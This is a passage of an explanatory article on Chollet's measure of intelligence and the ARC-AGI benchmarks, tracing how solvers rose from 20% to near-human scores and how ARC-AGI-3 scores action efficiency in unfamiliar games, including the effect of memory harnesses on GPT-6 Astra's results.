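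In Chollet's definition, every useful new example raises E and so lowers the score, but the formula doesn't count computation. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) is therefore wrong to say that the definition assumes unlimited data, though it is closer to the truth when it says the same of computing resources.

Later work has added some of these factors back. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) focuses on energy efficiency and treats a system's measured intelligence as depending on its hardware as well as its algorithm. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduced the games, treats the number of actions a player takes as a proxy for time, computation and risk as well as data.

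### Versions that a computer can calculate

*Towards A Measure of General Machine Intelligence* (Venkatasubramanian, Kar and colleagues, 2021) replaces H with a computable distance between programs. Language models write the programs by connecting ready-made blocks, such as one that opens a browser and one that saves a file. The distance between two programs depends on the largest part of the block diagram that both share, and runs from 0 for identical programs to 1 for programs with nothing in common.

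In one formula, the generalisation difficulty of a new task is exp(10 × d), where d is the distance from its solution to the nearest program in the training data. If that nearest program is a Google search, a new task that also saves the search results is at a distance of 0.297 and has a difficulty of about 20. A task in the messaging app Telegram is at a distance of 0.986 and has a difficulty of about 19,000.

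The multiplier of 10 therefore has an enormous effect, and Venkatasubramanian and colleagues say they based their constants on trends in their experiments. They also treat priors as a fixed number in those experiments, although differences in prior knowledge are a large part of what Chollet wanted to control for. They measure experience as the logarithm of computing power multiplied by training time, so their index includes some of the computation that Chollet left out. The systems get each new task as an English description without worked examples, so the index does not test whether they can infer a rule from a few cases.

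*Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds* (2026) measures difficulty exactly by using artificial worlds. Each world has a known set of rules, and the experimenters control how many and which rules they hold back from training. However, this approach limits the range of tasks. The first three levels of difficulty stay within what Chollet calls local generalisation, and the fourth is only a small step towards broad generalisation.

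### What the formula is good for

Chollet proves no theorems about his definition, and Gurevich finds the mathematics unconvincing. Gurevich does not think this matters much, because researchers usually take algorithmic information theory as inspiration rather than apply it literally, and Chollet's approach does not really depend on it. He likes the informal idea, though he doubts that intelligence is only efficient learning. He finds it hard to deny that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence.

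Gurevich also asked Leslie Valiant, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, what he thought of the definition. Valiant replied, "what real world phenomenon does it correspond to?" He considers intelligence too sprawling a concept for any model to capture, and has developed the idea of "educability" instead.

Chollet anticipated some of this criticism. He did not claim to have found the "one true" definition, and he quoted the statistician George Box's remark that all models are wrong but some are useful. That is a fair defence of his definition as a guide to research, but not as a formula that is supposed to produce scores.

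As a guide, the formula leads to a practical rule: if two systems can learn the same tasks and start with similar knowledge, the more intelligent one reaches a given level of skill with less experience. People can apply this rule without calculating H, but they have to judge whether the systems' starting knowledge is similar enough. Systems A and B would not qualify, because System B starts with much more of the solution.

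### Chollet's checklist for a benchmark

Chollet also turned his analysis into a list of requirements for an ideal intelligence benchmark. AI benchmarks usually report the percentage of tasks solved, as the original grid puzzles did, and that figure leaves out much of what he asked for:

| What the benchmark should do | What a percentage of solved tasks leaves unmeasured |
|---|---|
| State which abilities it covers and show that scores predict success on real tasks | Whether the score predicts anything outside the test |
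| Give the same result when other researchers repeat it | How much the score varies between runs |
| Use tasks new to both system and developers, and state how much generalisation they require | How far each task was from what the system and its developers knew |
| Control for experience, so that developers cannot buy a high score with unlimited data | How much practice the system had, and how quickly it learned |
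| List all the prior knowledge it assumes | How much more than this the system knew |
| Be fair to people and machines, with human-like priors and a human-sized amount of practice | Whether both had comparable knowledge and practice |

Good test design can meet some of these requirements, even though the percentage does not show it. Organisers can keep tasks secret, repeat runs and give everyone the same few examples. Chollet wanted to limit practice further by avoiding tasks for which developers can generate new data at will. This has proved hard to guarantee for public puzzles. Moffitt wrote generators that can produce as many new examples as anyone wants for each of the 400 public training puzzles, but they don't cover the secret ones.

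Chollet admitted in 2019 that his puzzles did not meet all the requirements on the list. He had not shown that scores on them predicted performance elsewhere, and he had no figure for the generalisation difficulty (GD) of any puzzle. He planned to estimate difficulty from how well people did on each puzzle, and to check whether those estimates matched an approximation of GD.

He also thought that marking each puzzle right or wrong was too crude, and suggested an interactive format that would come closer to his formula. The solver could ask for another "before" grid at any time, propose an answer and receive feedback, repeating this until it was reliably right. Its score would be the amount of feedback it had needed. If two solvers both worked out that the biggest shape falls, but one needed two rounds of feedback and the other needed twenty, they would get different scores.

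## How did machines reach human scores on ARC puzzles?

Chollet's original benchmark, which ARC Prize now calls ARC-AGI-1, came before his interactive format and marks each puzzle right or wrong. For years machines got most of the puzzles wrong. The winner of the first public competition, in 2020, solved 20% of the secret puzzles. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set from 2025, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Two people who took the secret ARC-AGI-1 puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

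At first, making language models bigger barely raised ARC scores. Scores rose when developers built systems that worked on each puzzle during the test, by searching, retraining or reasoning at length, instead of answering immediately from what they had already learned.

### The 2019 puzzles

ARC-AGI-1 consists of 1,000 tasks: 400 for training, 400 for public evaluation and 200 that Chollet kept secret. People designed them by hand. Chollet was wary of generating them with a single program, because a developer who worked out that program could solve every puzzle. Each task follows its own rule, so the training tasks can familiarise a solver with the format and the core knowledge without giving away any answers.

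A task has 3.3 demonstration pairs on average and usually one test grid, though sometimes two or three. Grids range from a single cell to 30 rows by 30 columns, in up to ten colours, and the median grid is 9 cells high and 10 wide. The solver has to build the whole answer, including the size of the grid, and one wrong cell makes it wrong. There are 10⁹⁰ ways to colour a 9-by-10 grid, so guessing is hopeless. Chollet originally allowed three tries per test grid, in case a puzzle was slightly ambiguous or the solver made a slip filling in the cells. ARC Prize now allows two.

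In a competition, contestants hand over their code and the organisers run it on a private set of puzzles, which numbered 100 for ARC-AGI-1. Most commercial models run on their makers' own computers, so ARC Prize has to send puzzles out to test them. In mid-2024 it introduced a separate, semi-private set of 100 puzzles for this purpose, accepting some risk that they would leak.

### Searching for a program

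In 2019 Chollet believed that no existing machine-learning technique could handle the puzzles. He suggested program synthesis, in which a computer writes a program to match examples of input and output. A developer would begin with a small programming language whose commands cover core knowledge, such as "find the connected shapes", "choose the largest" and "move down until contact". For each puzzle, the computer would combine these commands into candidate programs and keep those that turned every "before" grid into the right "after" grid. It would then rank the remaining programs by how simple or how likely they were, and run the top three on the test grid.

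The falling-shape puzzle would suit this method because it takes only a few commands to solve. If the language had 100 commands, there would be 100 million sequences of four, which a computer can try. But there would be 10¹⁶ sequences of eight, far too many to try one by one in a competition. Search therefore works best on puzzles with short rules, and it works only if the developer has thought of the right commands in advance.

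The 2020 winner used program synthesis to reach its 20%, and most other successful entries were also variations on brute-force search. In *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report that the entries together solved 49% of the secret set, counting every puzzle that at least one team got right. They conclude that nearly half of the puzzles may reward computing power rather than efficient abstract reasoning. The figure also suggests that many of the rules were short enough for a search to find. However, no contestant could have scored 49% just by pooling the entries, because nobody would have known which team's answer to trust on each puzzle.

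### Retraining on each puzzle

Between 2020 and early 2024, developers scaled up large language models more than 10,000-fold, but the best score on ARC-AGI-1 rose only to about 34%. A typical language model of that period answered a puzzle in one go. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stayed the same from puzzle to puzzle, so new examples could affect its answer only as text in the prompt.

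Test-time training changes a model's weights for each puzzle. The developers first train the model on a large number of grid puzzles. For each new puzzle, the software makes altered copies of the demonstration pairs by rotating them, mirroring them or swapping their colours. Rotations and mirror images alone turn three pairs into 24, and swapping colours produces many more. The software then trains the model briefly on these copies so that its weights fit the puzzle's rule more closely. The adjusted model answers the test grid, often in several rotated or mirrored versions, and the software picks the answer that is most consistent across them. It generally restores the original weights before the next puzzle.

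The alterations work because each one applies to a whole puzzle. Rotating every pair in the falling-shape puzzle by 90 degrees makes the biggest shape move sideways instead of down, but one rule still fits all the pairs. By choosing these alterations, the developers also supply the prior knowledge that a puzzle stays valid when rotated or recoloured.

A team called the ARChitects used this method to win the 2024 competition, the first that ARC Prize ran, with a score of 53.5%. Another team, MindsAI, reached 55.5% but did not publish its code, so it could not win a prize.

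### Reasoning at length

Shortly after that competition, in December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 did much better. o3 is a reasoning model, meaning that it writes a long chain of thought before it answers. On the falling-shape puzzle, such a model might test the rule that red shapes fall, reject it because the red cells in the second pair stay where they are, and then try a rule based on size. Its weights do not change, but each conclusion it writes becomes part of the text it uses for the next step.

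OpenAI's o3 preview scored 76% on the semi-private set at an estimated $200 per task. With far more computing power, it scored 88% at an estimated $20,000 per task, 100 times the cost for 12 more points. Chollet and colleagues describe this as the first result above the nominal human baseline. The versions of o3 that OpenAI later released to the public were weaker. At its medium setting, the released o3 scored 53%, slightly below the ARChitects' program, which scored 56% on the same set.

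In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) suggest thinking of a chain of thought as a program in ordinary language. A longer chain leaves more room to try ideas and check them. In one of their examples, Claude Opus 4.5's reasoning includes a plan to "re-examine the box configuration and explore alternative arrangements". But extra length is not always necessary. Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle using 96 tokens, or fragments of text, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, which reasons for longer, used 138,000 on the same puzzle. According to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*, scores typically level off as a model gets more time to reason.

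### The harder puzzles of 2025

Chollet and his collaborators started work on a successor in late 2021, well before o3, and ARC Prize released it as ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. They wanted to fix several problems besides brute-force search. Competitions had used the same 100 secret puzzles from 2020 to 2024, and contestants had received about 10,000 scores on them. Contestants could learn a little about the puzzles from each score by changing a program and seeing whether its score moved. The public evaluation puzzles had also turned out to be easier than the private ones. And since strong human solvers could do nearly all the puzzles without much effort, the benchmark could not distinguish between them.

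ARC-AGI-2 keeps the old format, so existing software still works with it, but the grids are generally larger and the rules more complicated. Chollet and colleagues wanted to test whether solvers could combine familiar ideas in new ways, and they describe several kinds of task that require this:

- Some tasks have several rules that interact. In one, the solver has to crop the grid to a framed area, resize the coloured objects and fit them into holes of the same shape.
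- Some have a rule that runs in steps, with each step depending on the result of the last. The solver may have to place objects one after another, for example, where each object determines the position and direction of the next.
- Some have a rule that depends on context. In one, the solver stacks shapes at the side of the grid, and a cue such as the colour of an outline determines whether they go to the left or the right.
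- Some use symbols that the puzzle itself defines. In one, coloured rectangles with holes serve as a key, so a shape with two holes takes the colour of the rectangle with two holes.

In a context-dependent version of the falling-shape puzzle, the biggest shape might fall if there is a grey cell in the corner and rise otherwise. A program for this needs one command to look for the grey cell and another to choose the direction. These commands make the program longer, so a search has to go through many more candidates to find it.

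The designers also removed overlaps wherever a single program would probably solve two puzzles. They then divided the puzzles into public, semi-private and private evaluation sets that people found about equally hard. The semi-private and private sets have 120 puzzles each.

At first, every existing method failed on the new puzzles. By May 2025 the scores on the semi-private sets included the following:

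| System | Method | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (medium) | Reasoning at length | 53.0% | 3.0% |
| ARChitects, 2024 winner | Test-time training | 56.0% | 2.5% |
| Icecuber, 2020 winner | Program search | 17.0% | 1.6% |

Chollet and colleagues generally treat ARC-AGI-2 scores below 5% as noise, so these figures do not show that any method was better than the others on the new puzzles.

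### Proposing, checking and revising

During 2025, developers got better results by running models in loops. A model proposes a rule for the puzzle, often as a short program. Because the demonstrations include the correct "after" grids, the software can test the rule by applying it to the "before" grids and comparing the results. If they match, the software applies the rule to the test grid. If they don't, the model gets feedback on what went wrong and revises the rule.

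These refinement loops resemble the program search of 2020, but a language model can suggest programs that already look plausible, whereas a brute-force search has to work through huge numbers of useless ones. Chollet and colleagues describe two examples from 2025. A system by E. Pang writes candidate programs in Python and builds a library of functions that guides the search. One by J. Berman writes its candidates in ordinary language and improves them over repeated rounds.

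Results from the company Poetiq show how much a loop can improve a model's score. Gemini 3 Pro alone solved 31% of ARC-AGI-2, at $0.81 per task. With Poetiq's loop, it solved 54%, which ARC Prize verified, but the cost rose to about $31 per task. TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) compares this with Gemini 3 Deep Think, which had scored 45% at $77.16 per task. Poetiq reported similar gains for Claude Opus 4.5, at about $60 per task.

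A loop can still produce the wrong rule, such as "any shape with more than three cells falls", which fits all the falling-shape demonstrations but can fail on the test grid. Solvers may submit two answers per test grid, which helps because a solver that finds two rules that fit can submit the result of each.

By 2026 developers were using such loops with newer models. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a solver by Noemon, built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, in which one part proposes a solution, another validates it and a judge chooses among the candidates. It scored 92.5% on the public training puzzles. Anyone can study those puzzles in advance, and many of them are ones that most people found easy, so the score is weak evidence of how the solver would do on secret puzzles.

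### Adapting during the test

Chollet and colleagues use the term "test-time adaptation" for methods that adjust to a task during the test. A program search finds a new sequence of commands for each puzzle, and test-time training adjusts the model's weights. A reasoning model builds a new chain of thought, while a refinement loop keeps rewriting a candidate solution.

In Chollet's terms, a network with fixed weights that answers in one go is only a skill program, because all its learning took place before the test. A system that adapts to each puzzle produces a new skill program each time, so at least part of the learning that Chollet wanted to measure happens during the test.

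All the top teams in the 2024 competition used some form of adaptation, and Poetiq's results show that more adaptation can help a model that already reasons. But adaptation alone does not explain the scores. o3 also reasoned at length but scored only 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025. Later reasoning models scored above 80%, so something else about them must have improved.

One explanation is that the machines had more knowledge to draw on. Chollet and colleagues argue that reasoning models do reliably well only in areas that their training data covers and where they can get feedback on their answers, and that human reasoning does not depend on knowledge in this way. Even Poetiq's loop needs an underlying model with enough knowledge of the kind of task. If Chollet and colleagues are right, some of the gains on ARC-AGI-2 may have come from training on similar puzzles rather than from better ways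 of adapting to new ones.

### From 3% to over 90% on ARC-AGI-2

Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026), in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, surveyed 82 approaches to the benchmarks and collected scores up to February 2026. The table below combines some of their figures with earlier and later ones. ARC Prize verified the score for GPT-5.6 Sol, while the score for GPT-6 Astra comes from OpenAI's own results table.

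| Date | System | Score on ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per task, where known |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 (medium) | 3.0% | |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 45% | $77.16 |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's loop | 54% | $30.57 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.8% | |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% | $13.62 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | |
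| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | |

The best models score only somewhat lower on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1. Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 96% on ARC-AGI-1 and 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, and by July 2026 the gap for Claude Opus 5 was about seven points. Vahdati and colleagues conclude that systems of every kind score two to three times lower on ARC-AGI-2, and that this indicates a fundamental limit on their ability to combine rules. That conclusion doesn't fit their own figures for the best models, though it holds up better for systems with small budgets.

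They also ask whether expensive models are closing the gap in reasoning or only masking it with scale. Higher scores are not enough to tell, because a company can raise a model's score with more computing, more training data or a better method, and the table does not separate these.

### The fall in cost

Chollet's formula does not include computation, so it would not penalize the more expensive run of the o3 preview for costing $19,800 more per task. ARC Prize makes up for this by publishing the cost per task next to each score.

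The cost of a high score on ARC-AGI-1 has fallen sharply. The o3 preview scored 88% in December 2024, and about a year later GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% at $11.64 per task. Vahdati and colleagues describe this as a 390-fold fall, using an estimate of $4,500 per task for o3. Chollet and colleagues put o3's cost at $20,000 per task, which would make the fall about 1,700-fold. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 93.0% at $1.88 per task.

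Either way, the comparison overstates the newer models' advantage. Vahdati and colleagues note that much of the fall in cost comes from systems making fewer parallel attempts at each puzzle during the test. The cheaper run of the o3 preview, which scored 76% at $200 per task, is probably a fairer starting point. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 17 percentage points higher at about a hundredth of that cost, which is still a large improvement in 14 months.

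Costs have fallen on ARC-AGI-2 as well. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the cost of Gemini 3 Deep Think dropped from $77.16 to $13.62 per task, while its score nearly doubled. These figures leave out what companies spent on training the models, and they can fall because a company lowers its prices as well as because a model needs less computing.

### The competition with a small budget

The best entry in the 2025 competition scored much lower than the commercial models. It came from NVARC, a team of two researchers at the chipmaker NVIDIA, and solved 24.03% of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The runners-up, the ARChitects, scored 16.53%.

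The contestants' programs had 12 hours to solve 240 puzzles on four NVIDIA L4 graphics processors, an average of three minutes per puzzle. They had no internet access, so they could not send the puzzles to a large commercial model. NVARC's entry cost $0.20 per task to run. Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% at 68 times that cost per task.

NVARC used a model with 4 billion parameters (weights), which NVIDIA describes as far smaller than some of the models it outperformed. The team built on the ARChitects' test-time training from 2024. It also generated many artificial puzzles to train on beforehand and combined its main model with components based on a very small network designed for such puzzles. Vahdati and colleagues report that the 2025 winners needed hundreds of thousands of artificial examples. The $0.20 does not include this preparation, just as the cost of a commercial model does not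 include its training.

Money spent during the test explains only part of the difference. Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% without a refinement loop at $0.81 per task, only about four times what NVARC's entry cost. It also benefited from Google's general training before the test, a much larger investment than NVARC's.

Reviewing the 2025 results, ARC Prize (2025) judged that better engineering could mostly close the remaining accuracy gap on such puzzles, but that closing the efficiency gap would require new scientific ideas. Its prediction about accuracy held up well, since the best commercial model passed 84% within about two months and 90% by July. Its view on efficiency is harder to assess. Costs have fallen quickly, but no contestant in 2025 came close to ARC Prize's 85% target within the competition's limits.

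ARC Prize's 2026 *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* gives contestants another chance to score 85% on the private puzzles without internet access. Prizewinners must publish their code, and the first eligible entry to reach the target will win a $150,000 bonus. Entries are due on 2 November, and ARC Prize plans to announce the results on 4 December.

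## How does ARC-AGI-3 score learning in unfamiliar games?

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize announced on 25 March 2026, consists of 135 games. Nobody tells players the rules, the goal or what the controls do, so they have to work these out by playing. Their scores depend on how many actions they need to finish each level. This format is closer to the interactive one that Chollet suggested in 2019 than the grid puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, which give solvers all the examples at the start.

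### A game without instructions

One of the public games is code-named cd82. Its developers keep its longer name private because it could reveal what the player has to do. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, with a bucket and, in the top left corner, a pattern. Pressing one key turns the bucket, and pressing another dips it in paint, but the player must still work out what the bucket is for. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the solution is to turn the bucket the right way and then dip it, to recreate the pattern in the corner. A player who works this out can complete the level and move on to the next of the game's six levels.

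*ARC-AGI-3* names four abilities that the games test. In cd82, exploration means trying out the keys. Modelling means finding rules that predict what an action will do, such as how the bucket's position affects where the paint goes. Goal-setting means deciding to aim for the pattern in the corner. Planning and execution means choosing a series of turns and dips, and revising it if it goes wrong. The grid puzzles mainly test modelling, because the examples and the goal are given.

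The controls are up to five keys, an undo action and cell selection. Nothing happens between actions, so quick reflexes don't help. Players can restart the current level, but a restart counts as an action and does not reopen earlier levels, according to *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026). Models get each grid as text, with a short prompt that begins, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win."

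Every game has at least six levels, and *Schema* (2026) counts 183 levels across the 25 public games. The first level is an easy introduction, and later levels add new mechanics and combine them with earlier ones. In ar25, for example, the first level involves mirrored movement, and the second also lets the player move the mirror's axis. A player who understands the first level therefore has a head start on the second but still has something to learn.

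ARC Prize set up its own game studio to design the games by hand. The games contain no letters, numbers, recognisable objects such as keys or flowers, or conventions such as green for "go". Players should need only core knowledge. ARC Prize counts gravity, momentum and bouncing as core knowledge, which Chollet did not in 2019. The developers considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs. They also ran random players, and wanted them to complete a level no more than once in 10,000 tries. They were less strict about introductory levels. For example, a random player completes the first level of the game ls20 once in 355 tries.

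Only 25 of the games are public. ARC Prize uses 55 semi-private games to test commercial models and keeps another 55 for its competition. It made both sets harder than the public games and gave them mostly different mechanics, so a developer who has studied all 25 public games should still find much that is new in them.

### From actions to a score

ARC Prize calls its score Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE, pronounced "ray". For each completed level, the formula compares the player's actions with a human baseline, which is the number taken by the median first-time player who completed that level:

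Level score = (baseline actions / player's actions)², up to a maximum of 115%

If the baseline is 10 actions, the scores are as follows:

| Player's actions | Level score |
|---|---|
| 9 | 115% |
| 10 | 100% |
| 12 | 69% |
| 15 | 44% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 4% |
| 100 | 1% |

An unfinished level scores zero. Squaring the ratio of baseline actions to the player's actions means that a player who needs twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25% instead of 50%, which ARC Prize considers too generous. *ARC-AGI-3* explains that the maximum level score is 115%, and ARC Prize's documentation and *VISTA* (2026) give the same figure. However, the formula printed in *ARC-AGI-3* applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132%.

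The score counts only actions that affect the game, so a model that reasons for an hour before pressing a key gets the same score as one that presses the same key immediately.

ARC Prize then combines the level scores into a game score, weighting each level by its number so that later levels count more. In a six-level game such as cd82, the weights add up to 21, so the first level is worth about 5% of the game and the last about 29%. A game score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels the player finished. Someone who finishes only the first five levels of cd82 can get at most 15/21, or 71%, however few actions they used. The total score is the average over all games.

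Finishing an early level adds little to a game's score, as Claude Opus 4.7's attempt at the seven-level game ka59 shows. The model finished the first level in 37 actions and never finished another. The most it could have scored for that level was 1/28 of the game's total, or 3.6%. It scored 2.04%, which implies a baseline of about 28 actions for the level.

ARC Prize says a total of 100% means that an AI matched the human baseline on every level, but the formula is slightly looser because a level score above 100% can make up for a lower one. Suppose a player earns the maximum 115% on each of the first five levels of a six-level game, but takes 25 actions on the last, where the baseline is 20. The player scores 64% on that level and still gets 100% for the game.

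To save money, ARC Prize stops a model that has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level. It expects this to have almost no effect on scores, since a level that took so long would earn at most 4%. But a model stopped on level 2 also misses the later levels, which are worth far more. It might have played those well if it had finally understood the game.

momom2, a user of the forum LessWrong, objects that the scoring is "close to a binary metric" because it punishes any result below the human one and hides most of any advantage above it. The second half of this is right, since using 7% fewer actions than the baseline earns as much as using 90% fewer. The first half is too strong for a player close to the baseline, who gets 69% for using a fifth more actions. Further away, the differences do become very small. Players that need five and ten times the baseline number of actions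 differ by only three percentage points.

### The revision of April 2026

The scoring rule was stricter when the benchmark came out. The baseline for each level was the second-best human player instead of the median one, and no level could score more than 100%. ARC Prize changed both on 14 April, and its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) lists no later change to the rule.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives two reasons for changing the scoring. In at least one level, an unlucky choice at the start could make the lowest possible number of actions unreachable, so a baseline set by one of the best human runs partly measured luck. Players could also beat the baseline easily on every level but one and still score below 100%. Under the old cap, the player in the six-level example would have scored 90%, even with the same baseline.

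Sources disagree about the first results because of the revision. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* lists Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as the top scorer at launch, with 0.37%, and Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.25%. In the revised table, Opus 4.6 leads with 0.50% and Gemini has 0.40%. GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.26% to 0.20% even though the new rule is more lenient, so something other than the formula must also have changed.

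### Half a year of scores

The main results on the semi-private games, under the revised rule, are these:

| Date (2026) | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| May | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% |
| By July | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the software around it |

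When GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, called the result both scandalously bad and scandalously good, because it was far below human performance but about 20 times GPT-5.5's score. He noted that if the trend on the chart continued, models would reach the top by the end of the year. Within weeks, Claude Opus 5 nearly quadrupled the record. According to The Decoder, it solved five games that no model had solved before, four of them at least as efficiently as humans.

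Much simpler programs had done better than the first language models on an early version of the benchmark. In a preview competition in summer 2025, the winning entry, StochasticGoose, scored 12.58% on three hidden games. It used a small neural network to predict which actions would change anything on the screen, and concentrated on those. The runner-up built a map of the states it had seen. Both relied on trying many actions to find a winning combination. Three preview games are too few for a fair comparison with the 55 semi-private ones, but the results show that a player can finish levels without understanding much about them.

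### Why GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 failed

To understand the low scores, ARC Prize examined 160 replays of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on the public games. Its staff wrote a correct strategy for each game and had AI coding agents compare it with the models' recorded reasoning, then people checked the findings. GPT-5.5 did not normally reveal its reasoning, so ARC Prize ran it in a special mode that drew out fuller descriptions. ARC Prize did not use that mode for the official score.

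The most common problem was that a model noticed what an action did but not how it fitted into the game. In cd82, Opus learned by its fourth action that one key turned the bucket, and by its sixth that another applied paint. It never connected either action with the pattern in the corner, and scored zero. In cn04, it correctly worked out how to rotate a shape and then place it, but pursued the wrong goal.

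Prior knowledge also misled the models, which mistook the games for Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban, Pong and many others. GPT-5.5 played ls20, a game about combinations of keys, as if it were Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks. The model based a theory of the whole game on a resemblance on the screen, then used its actions to test that theory. ARC Prize had kept familiar objects and symbols out of the games so that prior knowledge wouldn't give models an advantage, but a model that knows hundreds of games can still see irrelevant resemblances.

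Passing a level could leave Opus with a wrong idea of the game. It finished the first level of ka59 wrongly believing that a click teleported its character, but the level was easy enough for the mistake not to matter. The second level required matching and pushing shapes, and Opus kept clicking each target to "fill" it. In ar25, it recognised the mirrored movement by its fourth action and later discovered the movable axis, but then invented further rules about punching holes. Its score of 0.15% for that game implies that it took about four times the baseline number of actions even on the level it finished.

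Opus and GPT-5.5 both scored below half a percent, but ARC Prize concluded that they failed in different ways, which the scores alone would not have shown. Opus quickly settled on a theory and acted on it, even when it was wrong. GPT-5.5 considered more possibilities, often including the right one, but did not commit to any of them.

### OpenAI's experiment with memory

OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol could solve open problems in mathematics and finish *Pokémon FireRed* but scored only 7.8% on simple-looking games. Part of the explanation was the harness, the software that shows a model the game, relays the model's actions and controls what the model can remember. ARC Prize had said at launch that official scores would involve no harness, meaning none built specially for the games. But some software still has to connect the model to the game, and its settings can affect the score a great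 deal.

According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official software discarded Sol's hidden reasoning after every action. Sol still had access to its past moves and the brief notes it had written alongside them. When this record exceeded 175,000 characters, the software also deleted the oldest part. One grid has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold at most 42 full grids.

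OpenAI then ran Sol with two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the hidden reasoning from one action to the next. The other, called compaction, summarises the history when it gets too long instead of cutting off the beginning. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. It spent less time thinking before each action because it no longer had to work out the game again each time.

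OpenAI ran this experiment itself on the easier public games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, but Opus 5 earned its score on the semi-private games, where Sol had done much worse than on the public ones. Comparing Sol's two scores on the public games is more reliable, since the model and the games stayed the same.

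The experiment suggests that forgetting may explain some of the earlier failures. GPT-5.5 kept reconsidering what kind of game it was playing, as a player might if it kept forgetting its earlier reasoning. Forgetting explains Opus 4.7's behaviour much less well, because Opus carried its wrong theories from one level to the next. Sol still scored only 38.3% with its memory intact, so it evidently had other weaknesses too.

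### The two scores of GPT-6 Astra

When ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in September, it used two harnesses. Its Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter lets a model use the memory features its own maker designed. For Astra, these were the same two that OpenAI had tried in July: preserving the hidden reasoning and compacting long histories. ARC Prize published results for six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before acting. Five of them were as follows, with the cost of each run rounded to the nearest $100:

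| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

Reasoning effort hardly affected Astra's scores with the Provider Adapter. Even with effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7%, 34 percentage points more than its best result with the Standard harness. The 99.9% is the highest of several very similar scores, and the differences between them may well be noise. With the Standard harness, scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, and Astra did better at "none" than at "low" for no obvious reason.

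The fuller record of the game that the Provider Adapter keeps may matter more than the preserved hidden reasoning. If the "none" setting turns off most of the hidden reasoning, there is little of it to preserve, so most of the 61-point gap in that row would have to come from the fuller record. This remains a guess because ARC Prize's table does not separate the two memory features.

On games that Astra solved with both harnesses, the Provider Adapter's better memory also made runs about 3.7 times as fast and cut token use by 49%.

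Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW's own coverage had made the same comparison. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in about two months, which is still a very large gain and can't be explained by a change of harness.

### How Astra plays

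Astra kept unusually compact notes in a shorthand it made up. In one game, s5i5, it wrote the plan "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are the colours of two mechanisms that the player can lengthen or shorten. In another, wa30, it wrote "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", meaning that on turn 5 the player was at (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west. ARC Prize had seen similar behaviour in other models, including Claude Opus 5, which in July had translated games into algebra and written equations for reflections. But Astra's notes were more precise and contained more information. Such notes are especially valuable with the Standard harness, where a model loses anything it doesn't write down.

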